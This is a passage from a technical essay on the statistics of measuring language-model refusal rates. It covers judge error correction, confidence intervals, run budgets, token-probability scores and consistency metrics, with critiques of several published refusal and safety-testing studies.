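Two numbers describe a judge's errors under a yes-or-no rule. Sensitivity is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of other responses that it labels as non-refusals. In practice, "true" means the label that a careful human reader would give under the labeling rule. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for judges of correct and incorrect answers that works equally well for refusals:

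observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model refuses 1% of 10,000 runs, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Labeled as refusals | Labeled as non-refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True refusals | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other responses | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

The observed refusal rate is 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the responses labeled as refusals are not refusals. The judge is right about 97% of the time, but non-refusals are so much more common than refusals that even a small error rate on them produces more false refusals than there are real ones.

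At high refusal rates, the judge undercounts refusals instead. If the model refused in 95% of runs, the same judge would label 90.4% of runs as refusals. For this judge, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 37.5% and too low when it is above.

Judge errors can also make refusals look intermittent. If this judge's errors were independent from run to run, a prompt the model never refused would have a 46% chance of getting at least one refusal label in 20 runs. Real errors probably cluster on ambiguous responses, so they would affect fewer prompts, but each of those more often.

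### Correcting the rate

Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0392 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1), which recovers the true rate of 1%. The correction can also give an impossible result. An observed rate of 2% would give −1.1%, perhaps by chance or because the judge's specificity on these responses is higher than the tester assumed.

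A tester usually has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labeled by hand, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected rate θ:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The tester estimates Sp from m₀ hand-labeled non-refusals and Se from m₁ hand-labeled refusals.

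With 200 hand-labeled responses of each kind, the standard error of the corrected rate (the square root of its variance) is 1.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 3.2%. (Intervals made this way contain the true value in 95% of repetitions.) More runs would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from the estimate of specificity. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 1,600 hand-labeled non-refusals.

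When refusals are this rare, it is often easier to read every response that the judge labeled as a refusal. In the example, the tester would read 392 responses and discard the 297 that were not refusals. The tester would still miss the five refusals that the judge overlooked, but a count of 95 is much closer than 392 to the true count of 100.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, starts with the average of the judge's labels and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a hand-labeled sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares this approach with Rogan-Gladen-type corrections. Lee and colleagues chose the Rogan-Gladen correction because the alternatives can be biased when the hand-labeled responses differ from the test responses, for instance by having a larger share of refusals. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works only if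 the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

### How a judge can create a false trigger

If a judge is equally accurate in two conditions, its errors can't create a difference between them, but they do shrink a real one, to 92% of its true size for the judge in the example. A judge that is more accurate in one condition than in the other can create a difference where none exists.

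Suppose a tester suspects that telling the model the user is grieving makes it refuse more often. The true refusal rate is 5% either way, but when the model is told about the grief, many answers open with "I'm so sorry", and the judge mistakes some of them for refusals. Its specificity falls from 97% to 90%, while its sensitivity stays at 95%. The observed refusal rate is then 7.6% when grief isn't mentioned and 14.3% when it is. With 1,000 runs in each condition, this difference is nearly five times its standard error, so it would look like firm evidence of a trigger, and more runs would make the false result look more certain.

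Some evidence suggests that judging difficulty varies between conditions in real tests. In an experiment that used some of the screened prompts to test the effect of earlier conversation turns, Jordan's two judges disagreed on 18.3% of runs without an earlier turn and 11.1% of runs with one. One judge must be wrong whenever the two disagree on a yes-or-no label, but this difference does not prove that either judge's error rate changed by the same amount.

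Blinding the judge is one safeguard. Jordan's judges saw only the final request and the response, and were not told the model, the condition or the earlier turns. If the suspected trigger is a word in the prompt, a tester can show the judge the same neutral version of the request in both conditions. Blinding would not fully solve the problem in the grief example, because the apology is in the response itself.

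A second judge from another developer can help there, as long as the same phrases don't mislead it. The tester can repeat the comparison with each judge's labels and with different rules for disputed responses. When Jordan did this with five labeling rules, the measured effect kept its direction for eight of nine models. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, whose estimated effect was close to zero and changed direction under one rule.

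Of these safeguards, only human checks can catch an error both judges share. One of the paper's authors labeled 100 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of those responses, and the author agreed with them on 81 of the 89. In seven of the other eight, the judges labeled the response as declined but the author saw compliance. The sample deliberately favored difficult responses, so its error rates should not be used in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

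For that purpose, a tester needs random samples from each condition, labeled by someone who doesn't know which condition each response came from. With 200 hand-labeled non-refusals per condition, the tester in the grief example would detect the drop in specificity about four times in five. The tester could then correct each condition's refusal rate using the judge's sensitivity and specificity in that condition before comparing the rates.

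## Estimating a refusal probability from repeated runs

Once the labels are reliable, a tester can estimate the refusal probability from a count of refusals. This is simple for a single prompt but needs more care for many prompts, because a thousand runs spread over only twenty prompts can be much less informative than a thousand runs that each use a different prompt.

### The binomial model

If a prompt has refusal probability p and a tester makes n runs, the chance of getting exactly k refusals is

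P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The observed refusal rate, k/n, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is 30%, this comes to 14.5 percentage points for 10 runs and 4.6 points for 100.

The formula assumes that every run is a fresh conversation, that the condition stays fixed, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another. A chatbot with a memory feature may carry an earlier refusal into the next conversation. If a service stores its responses and returns a copy when a prompt is repeated, ten runs give no more information than one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which predicts how many responses a model will give before an unsafe one, also warns that responses are not always independent.

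Runs can depend on each other through a condition the tester can't see. Suppose a service applies strict checks in half of all sessions, chosen at random, and refuses the alien story 60% of the time in those sessions and never in the others. Ten runs in a single session will show either no refusals or roughly six, although the overall probability is 30%. Ten runs in ten separate sessions follow the binomial formula with p = 30%. Spreading runs over sessions and hours, then comparing the batches, is therefore safer. If the refusal probability is a steady 30%, the rates in batches of 20 runs should typically differ from 30% by about 10 percentage points. A much wider scatter suggests that the condition changed between batches.

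### Intervals for small counts

Three refusals in ten runs give an observed rate of 30%. The most familiar 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, computed as if p were exactly 30%, which gives 1.6% to 58.4%. But the standard error depends on p, and p is the unknown. Wilson's method, published in 1927, keeps every value of p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that this value of p would produce. With r for the observed rate and z for 1.96, the limits are

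[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For three refusals in ten this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 10.8% to 60.3%.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial formula directly. For three refusals in ten runs, it extends from 6.7% to 65.2%. A prompt with a 6.7% refusal probability would produce three or more refusals in ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and a prompt with a 65.2% probability would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

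A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of the refusal probability p was before the test. If every value was equally plausible, then after k refusals in n runs, p has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Result | Simple interval | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 refusals in 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% | 0.1% to 16.1% |
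| 1 refusal in 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 3 refusals in 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.9% to 61.0% |

The simple interval fails badly when the observed refusal rate is near 0%. After one refusal in twenty runs, it includes negative probabilities, which are impossible. If there are no refusals, the interval has zero width at 0%, even though twenty runs are not enough to show that the model never refuses.

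Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items with known true rates. Even with 100 items, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it about as often as intended at every size, and the exact interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which both take a line or two of code with SciPy, a scientific library for Python.

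The Wilson interval is a sensible default for refusals. The exact interval suits a tester who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95% and can accept a wider interval. The uniform prior is somewhat questionable here because many prompts have refusal probabilities close to 0% or 100%. After no refusals in twenty runs, it gives a posterior mean of 4.5%.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data many times, share the simple interval's worst fault. If none of twenty runs is a refusal, no resample contains one either, so the interval has zero width. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for small tests, based on extensive simulations. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That cutoff would rule out ten runs of a single prompt, which seems too strict because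 the Wilson interval for three refusals in ten is very wide but still usable.

### What zero refusals can rule out

Suppose a model answers a prompt in all 20 runs. A prompt with refusal probability p has a (1 − p)²⁰ chance of producing this result, and that chance drops to 5% when p is 13.9%. So the 95% upper bound on the refusal probability is about 14%. For n runs without a refusal, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The table's limits for 20 runs without a refusal are a little higher because two-sided intervals allow only a 2.5% error at each end.

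A prompt with a 5% refusal probability would produce no refusals in 20 runs 36% of the time. A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. That number rises to 299 for a 1% probability and 2,995 for a 0.1% probability. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds* gives the example of a one-in-a-million event that would go unseen in a budget of ten responses. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about three million runs.

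The same arithmetic limits claims about failures to refuse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests that try to get harmful responses out of a model. It takes 138 trials with no failures to favor a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% by two to one, and 458 to favor it by ten to one. A result that includes a failure can also favor the lower rate. One failure in 520 trials does so by nearly seven to one, because at a 1% rate the tester would expect about five.

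All of this assumes that the labels are correct, so a tester looking for rare refusals should read each response that the judge labels a refusal.

### How many runs to make

The number of runs needed depends on the margin of error the tester can accept. These figures are for a 95% interval around one prompt's refusal probability.

| Margin of error | Runs if the probability is near 10% | Runs if it is near 50% |
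|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 97 |
| ±5 points | 139 | 385 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 2,401 |
| ±1 point | 3,458 | 9,604 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Twenty runs are enough to tell a prompt that the model nearly always refuses from one that it nearly always answers, but ten refusals in twenty are compatible with a refusal probability anywhere from 30% to 70%. The tester should choose the number of runs beforehand, because stopping as soon as the result looks interesting distorts the interval.

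### Dividing a budget between prompts and runs

Testers often want an average refusal rate for a kind of request, such as fiction about religion, and use a sample of prompts to estimate it. The estimate then varies for two reasons: another sample would contain other prompts, and other runs of the same prompts would give other outcomes. For N prompts with K runs each, the law of total variance gives

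variance of the average = (B + W/K) / N

Here B is the variance of the refusal probabilities across prompts, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance across runs of one prompt. More runs per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

Suppose a model is run 50 times on each of 20 prompts, and that it never refuses half of the prompts and refuses each of the others with probability 0.4. The average refusal rate is 20%. Every prompt's probability is 20 points from that average, so the between-prompt variance is B = 0.2² = 0.04. The average within-prompt variance, W, is the mean of 0 and 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.12. The variance of the estimated average refusal rate is (0.04 + 0.12/50) / 20 = 0.00212, so its standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

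A tester who treats all 1,000 runs as independent would compute a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points, and report an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against this kind of pooling. To correct the standard error, the tester can compute a refusal rate for each prompt and divide the standard deviation of those 20 rates by √20.

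The pooled figure would be right if the tester had used 1,000 different prompts once each. Other ways of dividing the 1,000 runs among prompts give figures in between.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule for a similar kind of average. If the total number of responses is fixed and there are as many independent prompts as needed, sampling one response per prompt gives the smallest variance.

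One run per prompt is not enough to study intermittent refusals, because it can't distinguish a model that refuses half of the prompts 40% of the time from one that always refuses a fifth of them. Two runs per prompt are enough to distinguish these cases across a whole set. Among 500 prompts, the intermittent model would give different outcomes on about 120, and the other model on none. With a budget of 1,000 runs, testing 500 prompts twice instead of 1,000 prompts once raises the standard error of the intermittent model's estimated refusal rate only from 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points. But identifying which prompts the model refuses intermittently takes at least 20 runs on each.

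If new prompts are hard to write, Miller's rule is to add runs until W/K is small compared with B. In the example, W is three times B, so a dozen runs per prompt give most of the possible gain in precision. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the best use of the budget was to add questions first and then variants of the prompt's wording. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead repeats only selected tasks and uses the disagreements between repeats to narrow the interval. On a programming test with a budget of 1,100 responses, this gave a narrower interval than random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

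Prompts can also depend on one another. A hundred prompts made by rewording ten requests behave more like ten independent prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.6 points when each problem came from its own template, and 9.1 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. To correct for this, the paper multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of problems per template and ρ is the correlation between problems from the same template. The same formula applies to repeated runs of one prompt. In the 20-prompt example, m is 50 runs per prompt and ρ is B / (B + W), or 0.25, so the correction multiplies the pooled 1.3 points by 3.6, raising it to 4.6.

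### When only the given prompts matter

Sometimes the tested prompts are the only ones that matter. An app might offer users 20 fixed buttons that each send a set prompt, or a writer might care only about the alien story. The standard error then leaves out the variance between prompts, and in the example it is √(0.12 / 1,000), or 1.1 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions are public. Wang argues that most tests use their questions to measure a wider ability, so the standard error has to include the variation between questions.

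Wang calls the variation between runs prediction noise and the variation between questions data noise, and measured both on more than 100,000 pairs of models. Prediction noise was usually larger when two models were compared on the same questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The relative size of the two also depended on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

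These results don't carry over directly to refusal rates. Wang's data all concern correct and incorrect answers, and much of the data noise cancels out when two models are compared, because the same questions are hard for both. It doesn't cancel out in a single model's average. Wang also fits a simple formula to how difficulty varies between questions, and for a single model this formula implies that the two kinds of noise are equal. A refusal test that mixes harmful and harmless prompts will often have more data noise than that. If a model refuses half of the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, B is more than four times W.

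A tester can measure the balance with a few runs per prompt, but the observed rates vary more than the true probabilities do, because they include sampling noise. With five runs per prompt, the 20-prompt example would show a variance of about 0.064 between prompts instead of 0.04. Wang's correction, for observed rates r and K runs per prompt, is

B ≈ variance of the observed rates − (average of r(1 − r)) / (K − 1)

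Wang also shows that repeating a whole test a few times and comparing the totals is a poor way to measure prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one that used the results for each question.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied the binomial model to responses from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B to risky requests. The roughly 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety test built on regulations and company policies.

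Broadwater first ran every prompt three times on each model at temperature 0 to imitate an ordinary safety test, then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, labeled each response as safe and coherent, harmful, a non-refusal, gibberish, or a mixture of gibberish and harm. Every label except safe and coherent counted as a failure, but Broadwater also reported results under narrower definitions of failure for two of the models at temperature 0.

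| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or a non-refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, a non-refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse than GPT-OSS under every definition, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how gibberish is counted. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of responses and Gemma in none. The judge also had to label any response to a harmful request a non-refusal if it lacked an explicit refusal, even if it only changed the subject. Gemma's 14.1% of non-refusals may therefore include some that gave the user nothing harmful, and a tester who counts any response that declines the request as a refusal would get a different rate.

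In the temperature sweep, failure rates stayed broadly stable for three models, but the rate for GPT-OSS fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Harmful content and non-refusals made up only 1.7 of the original 8 points, so most of the fall must come from less gibberish. The judge's definition of gibberish includes repetitive and cut-off text, which greedy decoding and token limits can produce, so the sweep is weak evidence about how temperature affects refusals in this model.

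A separate calibration test on Gemma, with other prompts from the same benchmark, found failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 therefore added about 2 percentage points. At temperature 0, the failure rate on the main set of prompts was 14 percentage points higher than in the calibration test, so the choice of prompts seems to have mattered far more than the temperature.

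The number of runs in the study can therefore mislead. Each model produced 9,000 responses at temperature 0, and treating them as independent would give Gemma's 19.5% a standard error of 0.4 points. But greedy runs of one prompt differ only through small numerical effects and usually end the same way. If all 100 runs of each prompt had the same outcome, the 9,000 responses would contain only 90 independent results, and the standard error for new prompts would be 4.2 points. Broadwater notes that real runs may not be independent, and the error bars in the temperature sweep correctly come from resampling whole prompts. The schedule is still backwards, because it puts the most runs at temperature 0, where repetition adds the least information.

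A shorter paper on the same method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), reports exactly 100 unique samples for every calibration prompt at every temperature, and treats this as proof of real randomness. At temperature 0 that would be surprising if it meant 100 different texts, since Larsen got five identical greedy responses from Llama 3.1 on 643 prompts. It probably means 100 separate records. The shorter paper also gives the size of the main set as about 225 prompts, a figure that the longer one uses only to estimate costs. (Fifty runs on each of 225 prompts, including the judge, would cost about $0.95 per model.)

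Broadwater's main conclusion is that tests with few runs miss failures. Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989 on the ordinary three-run test, whereas the 100-run test showed a clear gap between them. However, extra runs under the same conditions make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The scoring rule gives 1 for a safe response, 0.5 for a non-refusal and 0 for the rest, so Gemma's labels from the 100-run test imply a score of 0.876. If all 270 responses in the three-run test were independent, chance would typically move Gemma's three-run score by less than 0.02. Something besides the number of runs must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the labeling or the serving software.

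Broadwater also found that fewer prompts had a perfect record after 100 runs than after three. This is close to inevitable, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three runs but less than a 1% chance of passing all 100. Repeated runs reveal which prompts fail occasionally, but they don't show that the average failure rate was higher than it had seemed.

The projection reported with these rates is about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. It would apply to a service whose users sent only these 90 prompts, in equal proportions.

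### Reading the probability from the model

Each sampled run shows only whether the model refused that time. When the opening words determine whether the model refuses, a tester who can see the token probabilities can add up the probabilities of the openings that begin a refusal. Miller recommends this approach when the model answers without reasoning first, because it removes the variance between runs. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts run once each, it would cut the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.6. With only 20 prompts, it would make almost no difference, because nearly all of the error comes from the choice of prompts.

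*Steering to Say No* (2026) gives a common version that uses only the first token:

refusal score = log(total probability of refusal tokens) − log(total probability of all other tokens)

If "I" is the only token on the list and has a probability of 0.32, the score is log(0.32) − log(0.68), or −0.75. A score of 0 means even odds. Because the score is continuous, it can show a prompt's chance of refusal rising from 1% to 4%, a change that would take hundreds of runs to detect by sampling.

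The score measures the probability of certain words, which can be a poor guide to refusal. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out that someone has to list the refusal tokens by hand. In the test that accompanies *SDialog*, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests to Llama-3 8B, so the list for that model can be very short. But "I" can also begin a compliant reply, such as "I'd be happy to help".

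A longer phrase avoids that confusion but misses other refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) scored prompts by the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would begin its response with "I can't", counting either of two versions of the apostrophe, and compared this score with labels for the model's full responses to 11,000 prompts. The phrase covered about 88% of refusals, yet on a balanced sample the score had an AUROC of only 0.764. This means that it ranked a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

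The scores also can't serve as probabilities. Habibi and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the score, and the cutoff that best separated refusals from answers in one of their splits was about −28, which corresponds to less than one chance in a trillion. They explain that the score was low even on prompts that the model refused. This is hard to reconcile with a phrase that covers 88% of refusals, and it may mean that the calculation didn't match how the model began its responses. A small mistake in the formatting that marks the start of a response could cause this.

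A tester can catch such problems by sampling 50 runs on each of a few dozen prompts and comparing the observed refusal rates with the computed probabilities. If they disagree, combining the two methods can still reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the response to the alien story prompt begins with "I" 32% of the time, and 19 of 20 continuations sampled from "I" refuse. Another 20 continuations, sampled from all the other openings in proportion to their probabilities, contain no refusals. The estimated refusal probability is 0.32 × 0.95 + 0.68 × 0, or about 30%. Its standard error is smaller than that of 40 ordinary runs because the share of responses that begin with "I" is computed rather than sampled.

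The probabilities must also match the deployed settings. Software often reports them for a temperature of 1 and before any rule discards unlikely tokens, so a tester may have to recompute them for the service's temperature and top-p. Some providers reveal probabilities for only a few top tokens, or for none. A separate classifier can also block a request regardless of the model's token probabilities. With a reasoning model, the tester has to average the probabilities over many sampled reasoning texts, each of which counts as one run.

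## What consistency scores show and what they miss

A refusal probability describes a single prompt, so to summarize a whole test set, researchers often run each prompt several times and compute a consistency score. The four common scores all depend on the prompts' refusal probabilities, and most also depend on the number of runs. The same model can therefore look consistent in a five-run study and inconsistent in a twenty-run study.

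### Four scores and their formulas

Suppose a model refuses a prompt in k of n runs, and the prompt's refusal probability is p.

The *flip rate* is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once over the n runs. For a single prompt, the chance of a flip is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

because the label stays the same only if every run is a refusal or none is. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, use the complement, the share of items on which all runs give the same answer. They write it TARa@N, for total agreement rate at N runs, which keeps the number of runs attached to the score.

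The *majority share* is the fraction of a prompt's runs that have its most common label, or max(k, n − k)/n. Larsen calls it the Safety Stability Index. As the number of runs grows, it approaches the larger of p and 1 − p.

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of runs that have the same label:

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

If a model refuses a prompt with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so their expected agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p). *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) uses the disagreement formula for attacks on AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores agreement as (2r − 1)², where r is the observed rate, so an even split scores 0 and identical outcomes score 1. Ri and colleagues measure disagreement between responses as 4q(1 − q), which equals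 1 minus that score when q = r.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable the label is, in bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The measure is 0 when the outcome is always the same and 1 when refusals and answers are equally likely. In practice, testers use the observed rate k/n for p. With more than two labels, the formula has one term per label.

If a chatbot refuses the alien story in three of ten runs, the prompt counts as flipped, with a majority share of 0.7, pairwise agreement of 0.53 and entropy of 0.88 bits. Seven refusals in ten would give the same scores, so a consistency score should be reported with the refusal rate.

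### What pure chance produces

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats each task as having a fixed but unknown success probability. The same statistical model gives the consistency scores to expect when a prompt's refusal probability never changes and there is no trigger.

| Refusal probability | Runs | Chance of a flip | Average majority share | Average pairwise agreement | Average entropy (bits) |
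|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 23% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 5 | 83% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 20 | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 5 | 94% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 20 | nearly 100% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The flip rate depends most heavily on the number of runs, so it has no clear meaning unless that number is stated. A prompt that the model refuses 5% of the time flips in 23% of five-run sets, 64% of twenty-run sets, and more than 99% of 100-run sets.

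With few runs, the majority share and the entropy also make a model look more consistent than it is. A model that refuses at random half the time has a true majority share of 0.5, but its measured share averages 0.69 over five runs and 0.59 over twenty. Pairwise agreement doesn't have this bias, but Rabanser and colleagues' version does, because it uses the observed refusal rate instead of counting pairs. Over five runs, the same model scores 0.2 on average on a scale where it should score 0.

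Real data show the same growth with the number of runs. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran each attack four times. Attacks succeeded in 46.0% of single runs, and 55.0% of attacks succeeded at least once in four runs. According to the paper, zero or four successes in four runs do not show that an agent behaves deterministically.

Discarding runs lowers the measured flip rate. When Larsen kept only the responses that two judges labeled the same way, the rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen treats this drop as an upper limit on how much judge noise contributed. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even with perfect judges, because each prompt had fewer runs left in which to flip.

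### Larsen's study of four small models

Larsen took 876 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and ran them on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every response as refuse, partial or comply.

Between 18% and 28% of prompts flipped over the 20 runs, depending on the model. Fewer flipped over the five runs at each temperature.

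| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 more than quadrupled Llama's flip rate but raised Qwen3's by only about half. The flips at temperature 0 come from rounding differences and, to some extent, from inconsistent labels.

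Temperature had a small but statistically significant effect on the majority share (p < 0.001), which fell on average from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1. With 3,504 pairs of prompt and model, even a shift this small is statistically clear. Kendall's W, which is 0 when the ranking of temperatures shows no agreement across prompts and 1 when it is the same for every prompt, was only 0.038. Most prompts kept the same label at every temperature, so for them there was no difference to rank.

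Different patterns could produce a flip rate like Llama's 23.6% at temperature 1. Every prompt might have about a 5% chance of getting its less common label on each run, or a quarter of the prompts might have an even chance of either label while the rest never vary. The majority share helps distinguish these patterns, since its average would be about 0.95 under the first and 0.92 under the second. Llama's average was 0.926. The comparison is approximate because Larsen used three labels, but it suggests that a minority of prompts with fairly even splits produced most of the instability.

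Copyright requests seem to make up much of that minority. Larsen sorted the prompts into topics by keyword and called a prompt unstable if its majority share was below 0.8.

| Topic | Prompts | Average majority share | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

About 100 copyright prompts were unstable. Llama had about 125 unstable prompts in total under the judge that found more of them, so copyright probably accounts for most of the instability. One request for a copyrighted passage produced ten refusals, seven partial responses and three full answers. Larsen suggests that models are unsure whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. A test set with fewer copyright requests would probably give a much lower flip rate for the same models.

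Many of the flips involved partial responses. Counting these responses as compliance lowered the average flip rate from 24.9% to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Subtracting these figures shows that the label moved only between partial and comply on 7.1% of prompts, and only between refuse and partial on 13.5%. The 20 runs included both an outright refusal and full compliance on just 4.3% of prompts, which is the figure closest to the usual idea of a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

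Larsen also reports that prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, with rank correlations of −0.47 to −0.70, and concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests. Much of this correlation follows from how the scores are calculated. When a model refuses a prompt in most runs, each run in which it complies raises the compliance rate and lowers the majority share.

Larger models may be more consistent. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and called a question consistent if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with up to 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of general knowledge questions, while three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 96% to 99%. Pinhanez and colleagues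 intend the nine-of-ten rule to represent 99% consistency, but a question that gets the same answer only 90% of the time would pass in 74% of ten-run sets. The study also tested multiple-choice answers, not refusals. Still, the gap between the two groups is large enough to make Larsen's percentages a poor guide to much bigger models.

### Pooling runs from different temperatures

The 18% to 28% range comes from pooling runs at four temperatures, so it mixes sampling noise with the effect of changing the temperature. It does not describe the behavior of any service that runs at one temperature.

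The prompt in the earlier example has one refusing opening at 40% and three answering openings at 20% each. Its refusal probability is 100% under greedy decoding, 77% at T = 0.3, 47% at T = 0.7 and 40% at T = 1. In a design like Larsen's, it would get about 13 refusals in 20 runs, so its most common label would be "refuse", even though most users at T = 1 would get an answer.

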